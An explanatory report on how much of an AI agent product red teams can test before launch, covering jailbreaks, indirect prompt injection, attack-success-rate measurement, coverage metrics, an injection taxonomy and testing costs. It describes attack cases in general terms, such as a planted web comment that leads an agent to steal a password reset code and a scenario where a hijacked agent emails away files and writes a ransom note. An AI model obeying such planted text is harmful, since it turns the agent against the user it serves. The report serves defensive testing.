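# Red-Teaming Coverage of AI Agent Products: How Much Can Be Tested Before Launch

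## What a red team tests when the product is an agent

In red teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and attack a system to find its failures before real adversaries do. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) traces OpenAI's use of outside red teamers back to the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. In those years, the systems being tested mostly produced text or pictures, and a tester could judge them by looking at the output.

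An agent product is a language model released with tools, permissions and safeguards so that it can act for a user over many steps. Unlike a chat model, which only answers questions, an agent may open websites, run code, read the user's mail and fill in forms before it reports back. It can therefore fail in what it does as well as in what it writes.

### ChatGPT agent as an example

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025 and has since retired it. Its help page, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, now directs users to a successor. ChatGPT agent is still a good example because OpenAI described both the product and its testing in some detail.

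OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), describes a model that chose which of its tools to use. It had a visual browser, in which it clicked and typed as a person would, a text browser for plain reading, a terminal for running code, and direct access to some services through their programming interfaces. It also had connectors, which let an agent read from or act in an outside service such as email or file storage, though at launch these could only read. The agent could summarise an inbox through a connector, but before it could act on a site, the user had to take over the browser and log in. All of these tools ran on a virtual computer that kept files and context from one tool to the next, so the agent could download a file in the browser, alter it in the terminal and inspect the result in the browser again.

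One complete run of this kind, from the request to the last action, is an episode.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published with the product's release, describes the agent's many safeguards, or measures that prevent or limit harm. OpenAI trained the model to refuse some tasks, such as gambling or moving money between accounts, and to ignore instructions planted in web pages. Automated monitors watched for attacks. The agent asked for confirmation before buying something or sending an email, and on sensitive sites a "Watch Mode" paused the work if the user looked away. OpenAI also restricted what the terminal could fetch from the internet, turned off the memory that ChatGPT otherwise carries between conversations, and banned accounts that broke its rules.

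Some of these safeguards are inside the model and others surround it, so a test result is hard to interpret without knowing which were switched on. For example, when OpenAI tested the model alone on attacks that would have required it to fetch sensitive data for the attacker, it resisted in 67% of cases, which left the rest to the monitors, confirmations and network limits.

A red team tests an agent in a particular configuration, which is one combination of task type, active tools, episode length, environment, permissions and safeguard settings. An agent that looks for flights with an email connector on and a bank session open is in one configuration. The same agent summarising a single document with every connector off is in another, where an attacker who injects an instruction can steal much less.

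### Two kinds of attack

In the first kind of attack, the attacker is the user, who wants help that the developer prohibits. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT agent to place a small bet on a football match, and it refuses. The user might translate the request into another language or make it part of a story about a character who bets. A trick that gets past a refusal is called a jailbreak, and this one would do little harm because it would place only a single small bet.

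Developers worry more about a universal jailbreak, a reusable method for getting prohibited help across many different requests. OpenAI's analysts expected that a malicious user seeking help with biological weapons would need to return to the model repeatedly over weeks or months, so a single lucky answer would not help much. Tests for universal jailbreaks therefore check whether one method keeps working. In OpenAI's bounty programme for ChatGPT agent, researchers had to complete a "ladder" of several steps with one strategy. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a study of filters built by Anthropic, tested whether red teamers could find one method that would extract detailed answers across ten target questions.

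In the second kind of attack, the user is the victim. Prompt injection is text planted in what a model reads to make it follow an attacker's instructions. It is called "indirect" when the text is in third-party content such as a web page or an email. OpenAI gives its customers an example in which a user asks an agent to check their calendar and recent emails, then find a restaurant for a group dinner. On a restaurant page, the agent comes across a stranger's comment containing instructions to find a password reset code in the user's email and send it to another website. The user may never see the comment.

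The weakness behind this is an old one in computer security. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests AI systems for security risks, explains in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* that current agents generally combine the developer's trusted instructions and untrusted outside data into one input, without clearly separating them.

A safeguard that works against prompt injections can be useless against jailbreaks. A confirmation request gives the victim of an injection a chance to stop the harmful action, but a user who wants that action will click yes. OpenAI lists confirmations as a mitigation for injections and mistakes, but not for users who ask for harmful tasks. A red team that tried only injections would therefore learn very little about jailbreaks.

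### Counting successes

Red teams usually measure the attack success rate (ASR), which *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines as the fraction of attacks judged successful. Teams can judge success and count attacks in many different ways.

A jailbreak's measured success rate can depend heavily on how replies are judged. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight jailbreak methods on three small open models, with 50 harmful requests each. One method translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its attack success rate was 96.0% under a crude judge that counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% under a language model that also assessed how specific and convincing the reply was. On one of the models, 31 of 50 selected replies had only translated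 the request back into English.

The count depends on the attempt budget, the number of tries an attacker is allowed against one scenario. Many studies score a scenario as a success if any try works. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that when $p$ is 1%, an attacker who repeats the same attack 90 times has roughly a 60% chance of succeeding at least once.

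Real scenarios vary more than the formula assumes. CAISI tried five injection attacks on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024 that is long out of date. The average success rate was 57% after one try and 80% after 25. If every scenario had had the same 57% chance on each independent try, the average would have reached almost 100% after 25 tries. The actual average was well below that, so some tasks must have been much harder to hijack than others, and a developer can't identify them from an average.

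Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that two success rates can be compared only when they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly. A rate per attempt and a rate per scenario do not estimate comparable quantities, even when both are reported as "attack success rate" (ASR).

### How a campaign runs

A pre-launch campaign begins with a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want and what they would have to do to get it. For biological misuse of ChatGPT agent, OpenAI identified two pathways: novices who want to make and use a known biological threat, and experts who want to create, modify or deploy one. It then worked with outside specialists to identify the steps where a failure would severely delay an attacker or deter them entirely. Testers also use a threat model to decide what gets less attention. OpenAI ran human red teaming on two risk areas for this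 product, biological risk and prompt injection, and relied on other evaluations for the rest.

Ahmad and colleagues describe a trade-off in which version of a system testers can access. Testing a model without its safeguards shows what it is capable of, but not how well users will be protected. Testing a product already on the market includes all its safeguards, but by then people are using it. Testers before launch usually get something in between. For ChatGPT agent, one group of jailbreak testers used a pre-release version of the web interface with early versions of the surrounding monitors.

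The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British counterpart of CAISI, got much more access. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), this included the company's internal policy on biological misuse, model variants with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of its monitors. OpenAI also switched off the account bans that would have locked the testers out. Such access lets testers find more in each hour, but an outsider would need far more effort to find some of the same attacks.

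Each jailbreak tester chose a scoring guide that matched part of the threat model and tried to score as high as possible. Testers could submit several conversations together if they were unsafe when taken together. Meanwhile, cybersecurity organisations looked for injections that would extract data from the product.

Testing an agent only with known attacks can badly understate how vulnerable it is. When CAISI tested its Claude agent in a simulated office environment, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and UK AISI then wrote new attacks for that model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held back from development.

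The submissions were then graded, and a subject expert guided the scoring of the biological ones. OpenAI reviewed some high-scoring submissions by hand and decided that its policy allowed the content, so an alarming result is not always a violation. Ahmad and colleagues point out that when no policy covers what a tester found, the developer has to decide whether to write one.

The developer then patches what it accepts as a failure, by retraining the model, updating a monitor or changing how the product works, and the testers try again. OpenAI and UK AISI went through such rounds from May 2025 until after the July launch, meeting about once a week. Successful attacks often become automated tests. One of the injection tests in the system card uses scenarios from red teaming, and ChatGPT agent passed 95% of it. Such tests help catch old failures that come back, but they cover only the kinds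 of attack somebody has already thought of.

Several groups take part in red-teaming an agent. Internal staff usually set the first priorities, since they know the model before anyone else does. Contractors bring skills that the developer lacks. For ChatGPT agent, they included biologists with doctorates, the testing organisation FAR.AI, and a vendor's recruits with no biology training, who tested how far the agent could help a beginner. Government institutes bring security expertise. Anthropic draws on a similar mix. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank red teamers recruited with the help of HackerOne, along with UK AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI. OpenAI also uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to search automatically for new injections against its agents in production.

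### Why an agent is harder to test than a chatbot

A grader can judge a chatbot by reading its answer, but an agent may do harm through a series of actions that each look ordinary. A user might want an agent to read a calendar, open a restaurant page, search the mail or visit a website, but in the restaurant example these actions add up to a theft. The most elaborate of CAISI's five scenarios required the agent to email the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and the sent message, and write the user a ransom note. If the agent only sends the files, a strict grader records a failed attack because the attacker's task is incomplete, even though the user has lost control of the files. Graders therefore need the whole record of what the agent did and a rule for scoring partial success.

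Each attempt also takes more time and money with an agent. In *What is ChatGPT agent, and how can I use it?*, the training company Pluralsight put a typical task at 5 to 30 minutes. In one experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unchanged requests to a small chat model 100 times each. Producing those 5,000 replies is a modest job for a chatbot, but 5,000 agent episodes at Pluralsight's durations would take about 420 to 2,500 hours of running time. A developer can shorten the wait by running many episodes in parallel, but this doesn't reduce the computing bill. A person or program then has to grade 5,000 long records, and all of this might cover only one configuration.

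Websites also change from day to day, and OpenAI noted that ChatGPT agent could approach the same task differently on different runs. An injection might therefore fail because the model resisted it or because the agent happened not to open the page containing it, and only the first is evidence about a safeguard.

The product can also change during testing. While the biosecurity organisation SecureBio was testing the agent's knowledge of biology before launch, the agent apparently stopped working in long chains of searches and code and began to answer after a single short step of reasoning. Its scores dropped. SecureBio was testing capability, but a red team looking for jailbreaks that week would also have been attacking a product that changed from one day to the next. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) acknowledges the general limitation that red teaming captures risks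 at one moment.

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), the product's successor, ChatGPT Work, can work on a project for hours, run on a schedule while the user is away, and act across connected apps. Each of these features lengthens the episodes or adds configurations.

A red team may not need to test every configuration. The attacks that CAISI and UK AISI wrote for the simulated office also worked in three other settings (travel, banking and workplace chat), so a weakness found in one setting may well exist in others. But this evidence concerns only attacks that succeed. An agent that resists attacks in the office setting may still fail to resist them in the banking setting. How much of such a product can a red team test with a limited number of testers and a few weeks before launch?

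## What coverage can mean for an agent

Coverage is what a red team tested divided by what it could have tested. For an agent, there are several reasonable ways to count both, and they can give very different results.

Suppose a company sells small businesses an agent that summarises email, books travel and pays invoices. Customers can run each job in short or long episodes, with the web browser on or off and confirmations on or off, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 configurations. Out of every 1,000 episodes, 800 are for email, 150 for travel and 50 for invoices.

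The company also estimates expected harm, which is the chance that a real attack succeeds multiplied by the loss it would cause. It estimates one cent per email episode, eight cents per travel episode and \$1.60 per invoice episode. Across its mix of 1,000 episodes, the totals are \$8 for email, \$12 for travel and \$80 for invoices. Finally, it lists five outcomes it wants to prevent: leaked mail, deleted mail, messages sent in the customer's name, unwanted bookings and payments to fraudsters.

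The red team tests only email. It attacks all eight email configurations using six known classes of injection technique and checks whether the agent leaks or deletes mail.

| What the team counts | Tested | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations | 8 of 24 | 33% |
| Real usage | 800 of 1,000 episodes | 80% |
| Expected harm | \$8 of \$100 | 8% |
| Attack techniques tried | 6 of 6 classes | 100% |
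| Harmful outcomes | 2 of 5 | 40% |

The company could truthfully report any of these figures, even though nobody has attacked the part of the product that pays out money.

Configuration coverage is the share of possible configurations in which the team tried at least one serious attack. It doesn't measure how hard the team tried, since one attack on a configuration counts as much as a thousand. It also depends on how finely the company divides its product. If the company added a medium episode length, the same campaign would cover 22% of the resulting 36 configurations.

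Measuring coverage as a share of real usage helps predict what a typical customer will experience. But attackers don't choose episodes at random. Someone who wants money will plant text in an invoice, even though only 5% of episodes involve invoices. Before launch, the developer also has to guess what usage will look like.

Expected harm is closer to what the company cares about, but estimating it requires probabilities for attacks that nobody has found yet. If the true figure for invoices were 16 cents instead of \$1.60, the email campaign's share would rise from 8% to 29%. Rough weights may still be good enough to decide where to test first.

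Technique coverage doesn't account for where the attacker plants the text or what they gain from it, so the email campaign can score 100%. Measuring coverage as the share of harmful outcomes tested accounts for what the attacker gains, but not the routes to it. A team might test for fraudulent payments by planting text on web pages but never in an attachment. This measure also includes only the outcomes that somebody thought to list.

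### What software testing offers

Software engineers have long used code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that run during testing. A branch is a point where the program can go one of two ways, and tests cover it fully when they make the program go both ways. The total is easy to count because a program has a fixed number of branches.

An agent product surrounds the model with ordinary code of this kind, called the harness, which passes the model's requests to the tools and enforces limits on them. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) measured how well the existing tests of real agent projects covered the branches in the harness that depend on the model's output. When the study grouped branches by component, the code that handles tool actions had the highest rate of full coverage, at 63 of 165 branches, or 38%. In a separate grouping by type of decision, policy guards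 had the highest rate, at 15 of 30, but the tests never exercised both outcomes of the other 15. The gaps were larger where a test had to recreate a situation that develops during a run, or where the possible values were open-ended.

These gaps are worth closing, since a failed policy guard leaves the agent without that safeguard. But a team could cover every branch of the harness and still know little about how the agent handles prompt injection. The same branch may send a payment the user requested and one a stranger requested by email, and the difference between the two cases arises inside the model.

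*AgentAssay* (2026) proposes a five-part coverage measure designed for agents. The simplest part is tool coverage, the fraction of available tools that the agent calls at least once during testing. If an agent has ten tools and the tests trigger three, its tool coverage is 0.30. *AgentAssay* acknowledges that a tool called once with a trivial input counts as much as one tested in many ways. In the invented product, a single one-dollar payment would count as full coverage of the payment tool.

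### Testing combinations

Some faults appear only when several conditions hold at once. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a program that fails only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. Engineers could test low pressure and high volume separately many times without seeing the failure.

Pairwise testing addresses this by including every pair of values in at least one test. Kuhn and colleagues describe an application that must run on three operating systems, two browsers, two network protocols, two processors and three databases, which makes 72 possible platforms. Ten tests are enough to cover all 57 pairs of values, because each test has five settings and therefore contains ten pairs.

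The same idea extends to combinations of three or more values, called t-way testing, where $t$ is the number of values in the combination. The engineer uses a covering array, a table of tests in which every t-way combination appears at least once. With ten on/off settings there are 1,024 possible inputs, but 13 tests cover every three-way combination. In general, the number of tests grows in proportion to

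$$v^t \log n$$

for $n$ settings with $v$ values each. Going from ten on/off settings to twenty raises the number of possible inputs from 1,024 to over a million, but by this formula the number of tests grows by only about 30%.

The case for testing only small combinations of values rests on failure data. In one NASA database application, 67% of failures were triggered by a single value, 93% by one or two, and 98% by three or fewer. In the other systems NIST examined, combinations of four to six values were enough to account for every failure. Kuhn and colleagues call this pattern the interaction rule and warn that pairwise testing alone may miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes testing all four-way to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", but adds "within reason!" and says this does not guarantee finding every defect.

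For the invented agent, six of the 24 configurations cover every pair of settings:

| Task | Episode | Browser | Confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Short | Off | Off |
| Email | Long | On | On |
| Travel | Short | On | On |
| Travel | Long | Off | Off |
| Invoices | Long | Off | On |
| Invoices | Short | On | Off |

This plan is better than the email campaign because it includes invoices and uses two fewer configurations. It tests each pair of settings among invoices, long episodes and confirmations turned off, but never all three together. That missing combination may be where planted text has the most time to influence the agent and nobody is there to stop the payment.

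### Why this transfers only in part

A covering array needs a list of settings with a few values each. Connectors, permissions and confirmations fit, and episode length does too if the team agrees on cut-offs. The text an agent reads doesn't fit, because it has too many possible values. In *SoK*, a study of how attackers construct prompt injections, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) consider a planted text of only 50 tokens (word fragments) drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are about $10^{250}$ such texts. A tester can sort them into groups, but can't assume that every text in a group will affect the model the same way.

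Agents also behave differently on repeated runs. A covering array tries each combination at least once, which works well when a fault appears every time its conditions hold. If an injection succeeds 10% of the time, a team would need 22 runs, by the formula for repeated tries, for a 90% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. Testing the six configurations above would therefore take 132 runs for each attack.

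Kuhn and colleagues raise another difficulty, which affects all software testing: the tester has to know what the correct result should be. With an agent, many sequences of actions may be acceptable, so somebody has to judge each record.

The interaction rule may not hold for attacks. NIST derived it from failures in medical devices, a browser, a server and the NASA database, where nobody was searching for the rare combination that fails. If one configuration in a thousand is vulnerable, ordinary customers will seldom run into it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

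Engineers can remove some of the variation. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) recommends "mocking", in which scripted replies replace the model's own so that every run is the same. This is a sensible way to check that a payment limit works when a request exceeds it. It can't show whether an injection would make the model produce such a request, because the model is no longer in the test.

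Combinatorial testing is therefore useful for choosing which configurations to attack. The team still has to decide which attacks to try in each one.

### A taxonomy of injection techniques

Damianakis and Psounis try to make the space of attacks manageable with PIAtlas, a taxonomy that classifies injections by how the attacker constructs the text. They held the attacker's request constant (for example, that an email assistant send meeting notes to an outside address) and identified six other parts of the text that an attacker could change to make the model comply. Each part corresponds to a class in the taxonomy.

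| Class | What the attacker changes | Example in general terms |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Telling the model to drop its earlier task |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | Making a web comment look like a system message |
| Obfuscation | How easily a check can read the text | Switching to another language |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Claiming to be the user's boss |
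| Scenario framing | The situation | Presenting the task as a game |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | Forbidding a refusal |

The classes divide into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a companion paper about an automated attacker that works through the taxonomy, lists 132 sub-techniques because it adds an entry for a technique that had none. The denominator will keep growing as people discover new attacks, so a product's technique coverage can fall without any change to the product or its tests.

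Technique coverage can mean the share of techniques a team tried or the share it found to work. The AUTOPI paper uses the second meaning, which counts a technique once it has produced at least one successful injection. A high score on this measure means the attacker succeeded with a large share of the techniques, so the agent is vulnerable to them. In the invented campaign, the team tried all six classes, but if only two had worked, its coverage by this measure would be 33%.

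Damianakis and Psounis labelled 8,663 attack templates from public datasets to see what existing tests include. Of four benchmarks that researchers commonly use to evaluate defences for agents, InjecAgent and ASB each cover two of the six classes, and AgentDojo and AgentDyn each cover four. A class counts as covered only if at least 5% of a benchmark's templates use it. None of the four benchmarks contains an injection that uses scenario framing, so an agent could score perfectly on AgentDojo and still fall for an injection presented as a game.

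People attacking a defended system seem to use a different mix of techniques from the one in benchmarks. In a sample from LLMail-Inject, a public contest to attack a simulated email assistant, 69% of the templates used obfuscation, compared with 5% in the collected benchmarks. But only about 2% of the distinct submissions to this contest and one other achieved their goal, so these figures reflect what attackers tried more than what worked.

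Damianakis and Psounis compared the six-class taxonomy with 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes and found none that needed a seventh class. This is only moderate evidence that the taxonomy is complete, because they did the comparison themselves, using their own definitions. They call the six classes a heuristic and give criteria for adding another.

By design, PIAtlas also leaves out how the text reaches the model and what the attacker wants. Damianakis and Psounis examined 13 disclosed incidents and found that in many of them the decisive trick was how the text was delivered, such as by hiding it in a web page's code. A team could therefore try every technique in PIAtlas and still miss the delivery channel that makes an attack work. The taxonomy also excludes dedicated jailbreak benchmarks, so a team testing for universal jailbreaks would need another list.

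### Why leaving out a technique flatters the system

An attacker needs only one technique that works, so leaving a class of attacks out of a test meant to measure the worst case can make the system look stronger than it is, but never weaker.

The AUTOPI paper states this as an inequality. Let $C$ be the set of all classes and $S$ the classes that a team tested. Let $R_c(f)$ be the share of scenarios in which system $f$ survives an attacker who tries as hard as possible but uses only class $c$. Then

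$$\min_{c \in S} R_c(f) \;\ge\; \min_{c \in C} R_c(f).$$

The inequality holds because every class in $S$ is also in $C$, which means the minimum on the right already accounts for the lowest survival rate among the tested classes. The two sides are equal only if the team tested the weakest class, or one tied with it.

Suppose the invented agent's survival rates, in the order of the table above, are 95%, 80%, 90%, 85%, 60% and 88%. A team that tests only the first four classes will report a worst case of 80%, when the true figure is 60%. Adding scenario framing to the test would lower the reported worst case to 60%, while adding output coercion instead would leave it at 80%.

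An attack success rate averaged over techniques, by contrast, can make a system look better or worse than it is, depending on which techniques testers leave out. The agent's average survival rate over all six classes is 83%, but a team that tested only structural spoofing and scenario framing would report 70%.

The inequality also assumes that the attacker tries as hard as possible within each class, which real attackers may not do. The AUTOPI paper cites a Google DeepMind test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When the testers restricted the attacker to one form of structural spoofing, the model withstood it in only 36%. The attacker did better with fewer options, which suggests that the general search had not explored that technique thoroughly. Weak effort within a class makes the system look stronger than it is, as can leaving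 out the class entirely.

Testing each class separately, even exhaustively, could overestimate how well the system holds up, because attackers can combine classes. The median template in the benchmark collection spans two. An attacker who can combine classes can also use any one alone, so the system's survival rate against that attacker can't be higher than its lowest rate against a single class.

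The same inequality holds if $C$ is a set of configurations or harmful outcomes. In the invented product, the weakest email configuration can't be weaker than the weakest configuration overall. If the weakness is in paying invoices, the email campaign will miss it.

### Counting distinct vulnerabilities

Some of these definitions can be combined. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra et al., 2026) describes an automated red-teaming system, developed mainly at Google, that counts unique vulnerabilities. Each one is a combination of a harmful consequence, an injection method and an environment (the place where the attacker plants the text) that has succeeded in at least one test. In one test, the attacker's text was in the title of a Slack channel, and the agent invited outsiders into the workspace. Further successes with the same combination raise the attack success rate (here, the share of executed tests that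 succeed) but not the count.

ASPIRE uses two language-model "experts" to choose its tests. The explore expert looks for untested environments and consequences, while the exploit expert repeats and extends attacks that look promising. He and colleagues ran the system with each expert alone and with both together:

| Search | Attack success rate | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
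| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

A developer who chose between the two single-expert searches by success rate would pick the one that found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities as the other. Exploration also seems to help the exploit expert, since the two experts together had the highest success rate.

The choice of measure also affects which defence looks best. The AUTOPI paper reports tests of three defences on AgentDojo, where the attack success rate was 52.4% without a defence. PI-Guard, a model trained to detect injections, reduced the rate most, to 42.0%. MELON, which reruns the agent with the user's task masked and looks for actions that don't depend on that task, reduced it only to 51.0%. But in the same experiments, MELON removed more of the unique vulnerabilities, 18.8% compared with 12.5% for PI-Guard. None of the defences reduced the number of injection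 methods that worked.

A count of triples doesn't show whether they are clustered, for example whether most of them lead to the same consequence. He and colleagues therefore measure how evenly the successful triples are spread, from 0, where all fall into one category, to 1, where every category has an equal share. Attacks run by Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite succeeded more often than those run by GPT-5.6-luna on both benchmarks, but their consequences were less evenly spread, with a score of 0.593 compared with 0.874 for GPT-5.6-luna.

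He et al. report that ASPIRE reached 98.4% of the tools and every environment, which they can calculate because the simulated products have fixed lists of both. ASPIRE's coverage of triples can't be given as a percentage, because the consequences and methods come partly from the system's own proposals for each target and nobody knows how many triples were possible. Counts from different products aren't comparable either. For the same reason, ASPIRE's map of an agent lists failed attempts separately from untested ones, and neither counts as proof of security.

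## How much a budget of hours and computing can test

The small-business agent in the last section had only 24 configurations, so its red team could have attacked every one. A product with more connectors has far more. Consider a larger invented agent, for which every number in this table is an assumption:

| Setting | Assumed range | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Connectors | One to three active, out of 20 | 1,350 sets |
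| Task type | Booking, research, payments and so on | 10 |
| Episode length | From very short to very long | 4 |
| Environment | Where the agent works, such as a browser or an inbox | 5 |

The connector sets consist of 20 single connectors, 190 pairs and 1,140 triples:

$$\binom{20}{1}+\binom{20}{2}+\binom{20}{3}=20+190+1{,}140=1{,}350$$

Multiplying by the other settings gives 1,350 × 10 × 4 × 5 = 270,000 configurations, with permissions and safeguard settings held fixed. Adding a single on/off permission would double that total. Allowing a fourth active connector instead would raise it to 1.24 million.

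### What the hours buy

If a tester runs one episode at a time and spends an average of 15 minutes on each, including reading the record, a 40-hour week allows 160 episodes, enough to test 0.06% of the configurations. A campaign of 5,000 hours, about two and a half years of one person's work, allows 20,000 episodes and covers 7.4%. Both percentages assume one attempt per configuration.

The answer depends heavily on how long an episode takes:

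| Average episode | Episodes in 40 hours | Coverage | Episodes in 5,000 hours | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 480 | 0.18% | 60,000 | 22% |
| 15 minutes | 160 | 0.06% | 20,000 | 7.4% |
| 30 minutes | 80 | 0.03% | 10,000 | 3.7% |
| 2 hours | 20 | 0.007% | 2,500 | 0.9% |

The first three rows cover the range Pluralsight gave for a typical ChatGPT agent task. The last row is closer to the tasks of newer products that work for hours at a time.

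Programs can run many episodes at once. A million automated episodes of 15 minutes would take 250,000 hours one after another, but about ten days on a thousand parallel copies. That would allow an average of 3.7 attempts per configuration, but if the program picked configurations at random, it would still miss about 2.5% of them, or some 6,700.

But each attempt uses only one injection technique. Combining the 270,000 configurations with the 34 techniques in the PIAtlas taxonomy gives 9.18 million combinations, and a million episodes can test at most 11% of them.

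### Covering pairs instead

Pairwise testing needs far fewer runs. Each connector has to appear at least once with each task type, which makes 20 × 10 = 200 pairs. An episode has one task and at most three connectors, so it covers at most three of these pairs, and the team needs at least 67 episodes. A real plan may need a few more, but 67 episodes take only about 17 hours. One working week, which is enough to test only 0.06% of the configurations, could therefore be enough to cover all 200 pairs.

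The minimum number of episodes rises quickly as the team tests more combinations. If the team treats technique as another setting, it has to test each of the 34 techniques with each of the ten task types. An episode that uses one technique covers only one such pair, so the minimum becomes 340 episodes, or 85 hours. Testing every set of three connectors together takes at least 1,140 episodes, or 285 hours, even if the team deliberately varies nothing else.

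These plans also may run each combination only once. Testing for an injection that works only 10% of the time calls for 22 runs of each combination, which would turn the 67 episodes into 1,474 and take nearly 370 hours.

### What an episode costs

For automated campaigns, computing costs matter more than hours. Developers charge for language models by the token. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the product page for the company's most capable model, lists new input at \$10 per million tokens and cached input, which is text the model has already processed, at \$1. OpenAI's price table lists output at \$50 per million tokens.

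The discount matters because an agent rereads its history at every step. Assume that a 15-minute episode has 40 steps, and that each step adds 2,000 tokens of web pages or tool results and 500 tokens that the model writes. By the end, the model has read 80,000 new tokens and written 20,000. It has also reread everything from the earlier steps each time, which comes to

$$2{,}500\times(0+1+\dots+39)=1.95\text{ million tokens.}$$

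With Astra, the new input costs \$0.80, the output \$1.00 and the rereading \$1.95, for a total of \$3.75. The total excludes fees for tools and for storing text in the cache.

Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the rereading, so cost rises faster than length:

| Steps | Running time | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 minutes | \$3.75 | \$1.88 | \$0.75 |
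| 80 | 30 minutes | \$11.50 | \$5.75 | \$2.30 |
| 160 | 1 hour | \$39.00 | \$19.50 | \$7.80 |

The Opus column uses the rates in Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing*, which are half of Astra's. Sol's rates are a fifth of Astra's. At these prices, a million 15-minute episodes would cost \$3.75 million with Astra and \$750,000 with Sol. Trying each of the 9.18 million combinations of configuration and technique once would cost about \$34 million with Astra. An outside tester without free access would pay about the list price, but a developer testing its own model may pay much less.

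Prices for cached text vary more than the other prices. Anthropic charges \$0.25 per million cached tokens for Claude Fable 5.1. At that rate, the rereading in an hour-long episode would cost about \$8, compared with nearly \$32 at Astra's rate. Testing would also cost less if the product shortened its own history or the model needed fewer steps. OpenAI claims it trained Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries.

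Testing a cheaper model is a useful saving only if the product runs on that model. A million episodes with Sol would reveal little about Astra's refusals, because the two models' safeguards may differ. Grading can be made cheaper without changing the model being tested. Anthropic halves its prices for batch processing, which is for customers who don't need an immediate reply. At that rate, having Opus 5 read a 100,000-token record would cost \$0.25, or \$250,000 for a million records, excluding the cost of writing verdicts.

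### What a clean result rules out

Suppose the team draws its 160 episodes at random and every attack fails. If attacks of this kind really succeed with probability $p$, the chance of 160 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{160}$. That chance is 5% when $p$ is about 1.9%. Higher success rates would make a clean result even less likely, so statisticians take 1.9% as the upper limit at 95% confidence. In general,

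$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\text{gives}\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

which is known as the rule of three.

A success rate of 1.9% would mean 19,000 successful attacks per million attacked tasks. The real rate may be much lower, but 160 clean episodes aren't enough to show that. With 20,000 clean episodes, the upper limit falls to 150 per million, and with a million it falls to three per million. A single success among the 160 would raise the limit from 1.9% to about 3%.

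Even a low limit on the success rate per attempt offers little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. A 1% chance of success per attempt becomes 63% over 100 independent attempts. A red team that ran 160 episodes against the same weakness would have a 20% chance of seeing no success, in which case it would report a clean test of a product that an attacker could break more often than not in 100 attempts.

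Real scenarios also differ in difficulty, which is why 25 tries raised the average attack success rate only from 57% to 80% in the hijacking test that CAISI published in January 2025. The test's five tasks also differed in their stakes. One had the agent send a harmless email to a stranger, while another had it download and run a malicious script, which could give the attacker access to the user's computer. The script attack often succeeded. CAISI warned developers not to dismiss the theft of the user's files, which rarely succeeded, because the damage would be much greater.

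CAISI recommends trying an attack several times wherever a real attacker could easily repeat it, but repeated attempts reduce the number of configurations a budget can cover. At 25 attempts each, the 160 episodes cover six configurations of the invented agent, and a million episodes cover only 40,000, or 15% of the total.

### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers who certify aircraft software ran into these limits decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours between failures. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

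Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also asked whether fixing bugs along the way would help. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six bugs. They extended that trend to the aviation target and found that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs. Finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years, because each bug causes a failure less often than the one before.

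Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean test should lead an observer to believe. They assumed an observer who knows nothing about the system beforehand and sees it run for a time $t_0$ without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time $t$ without failing is then

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

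A system that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of lasting as long again. If time is counted in episodes, then after 160 clean episodes there is a 50% chance that the next 160 will also be clean, but only a 9% chance that the next 1,600 will be.

An observer with good reasons to trust the system can expect more, but most of the confidence comes from those reasons. Littlewood and Strigini describe someone who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours but will test for only a thousand. That person essentially has to believe in those odds before the test begins.

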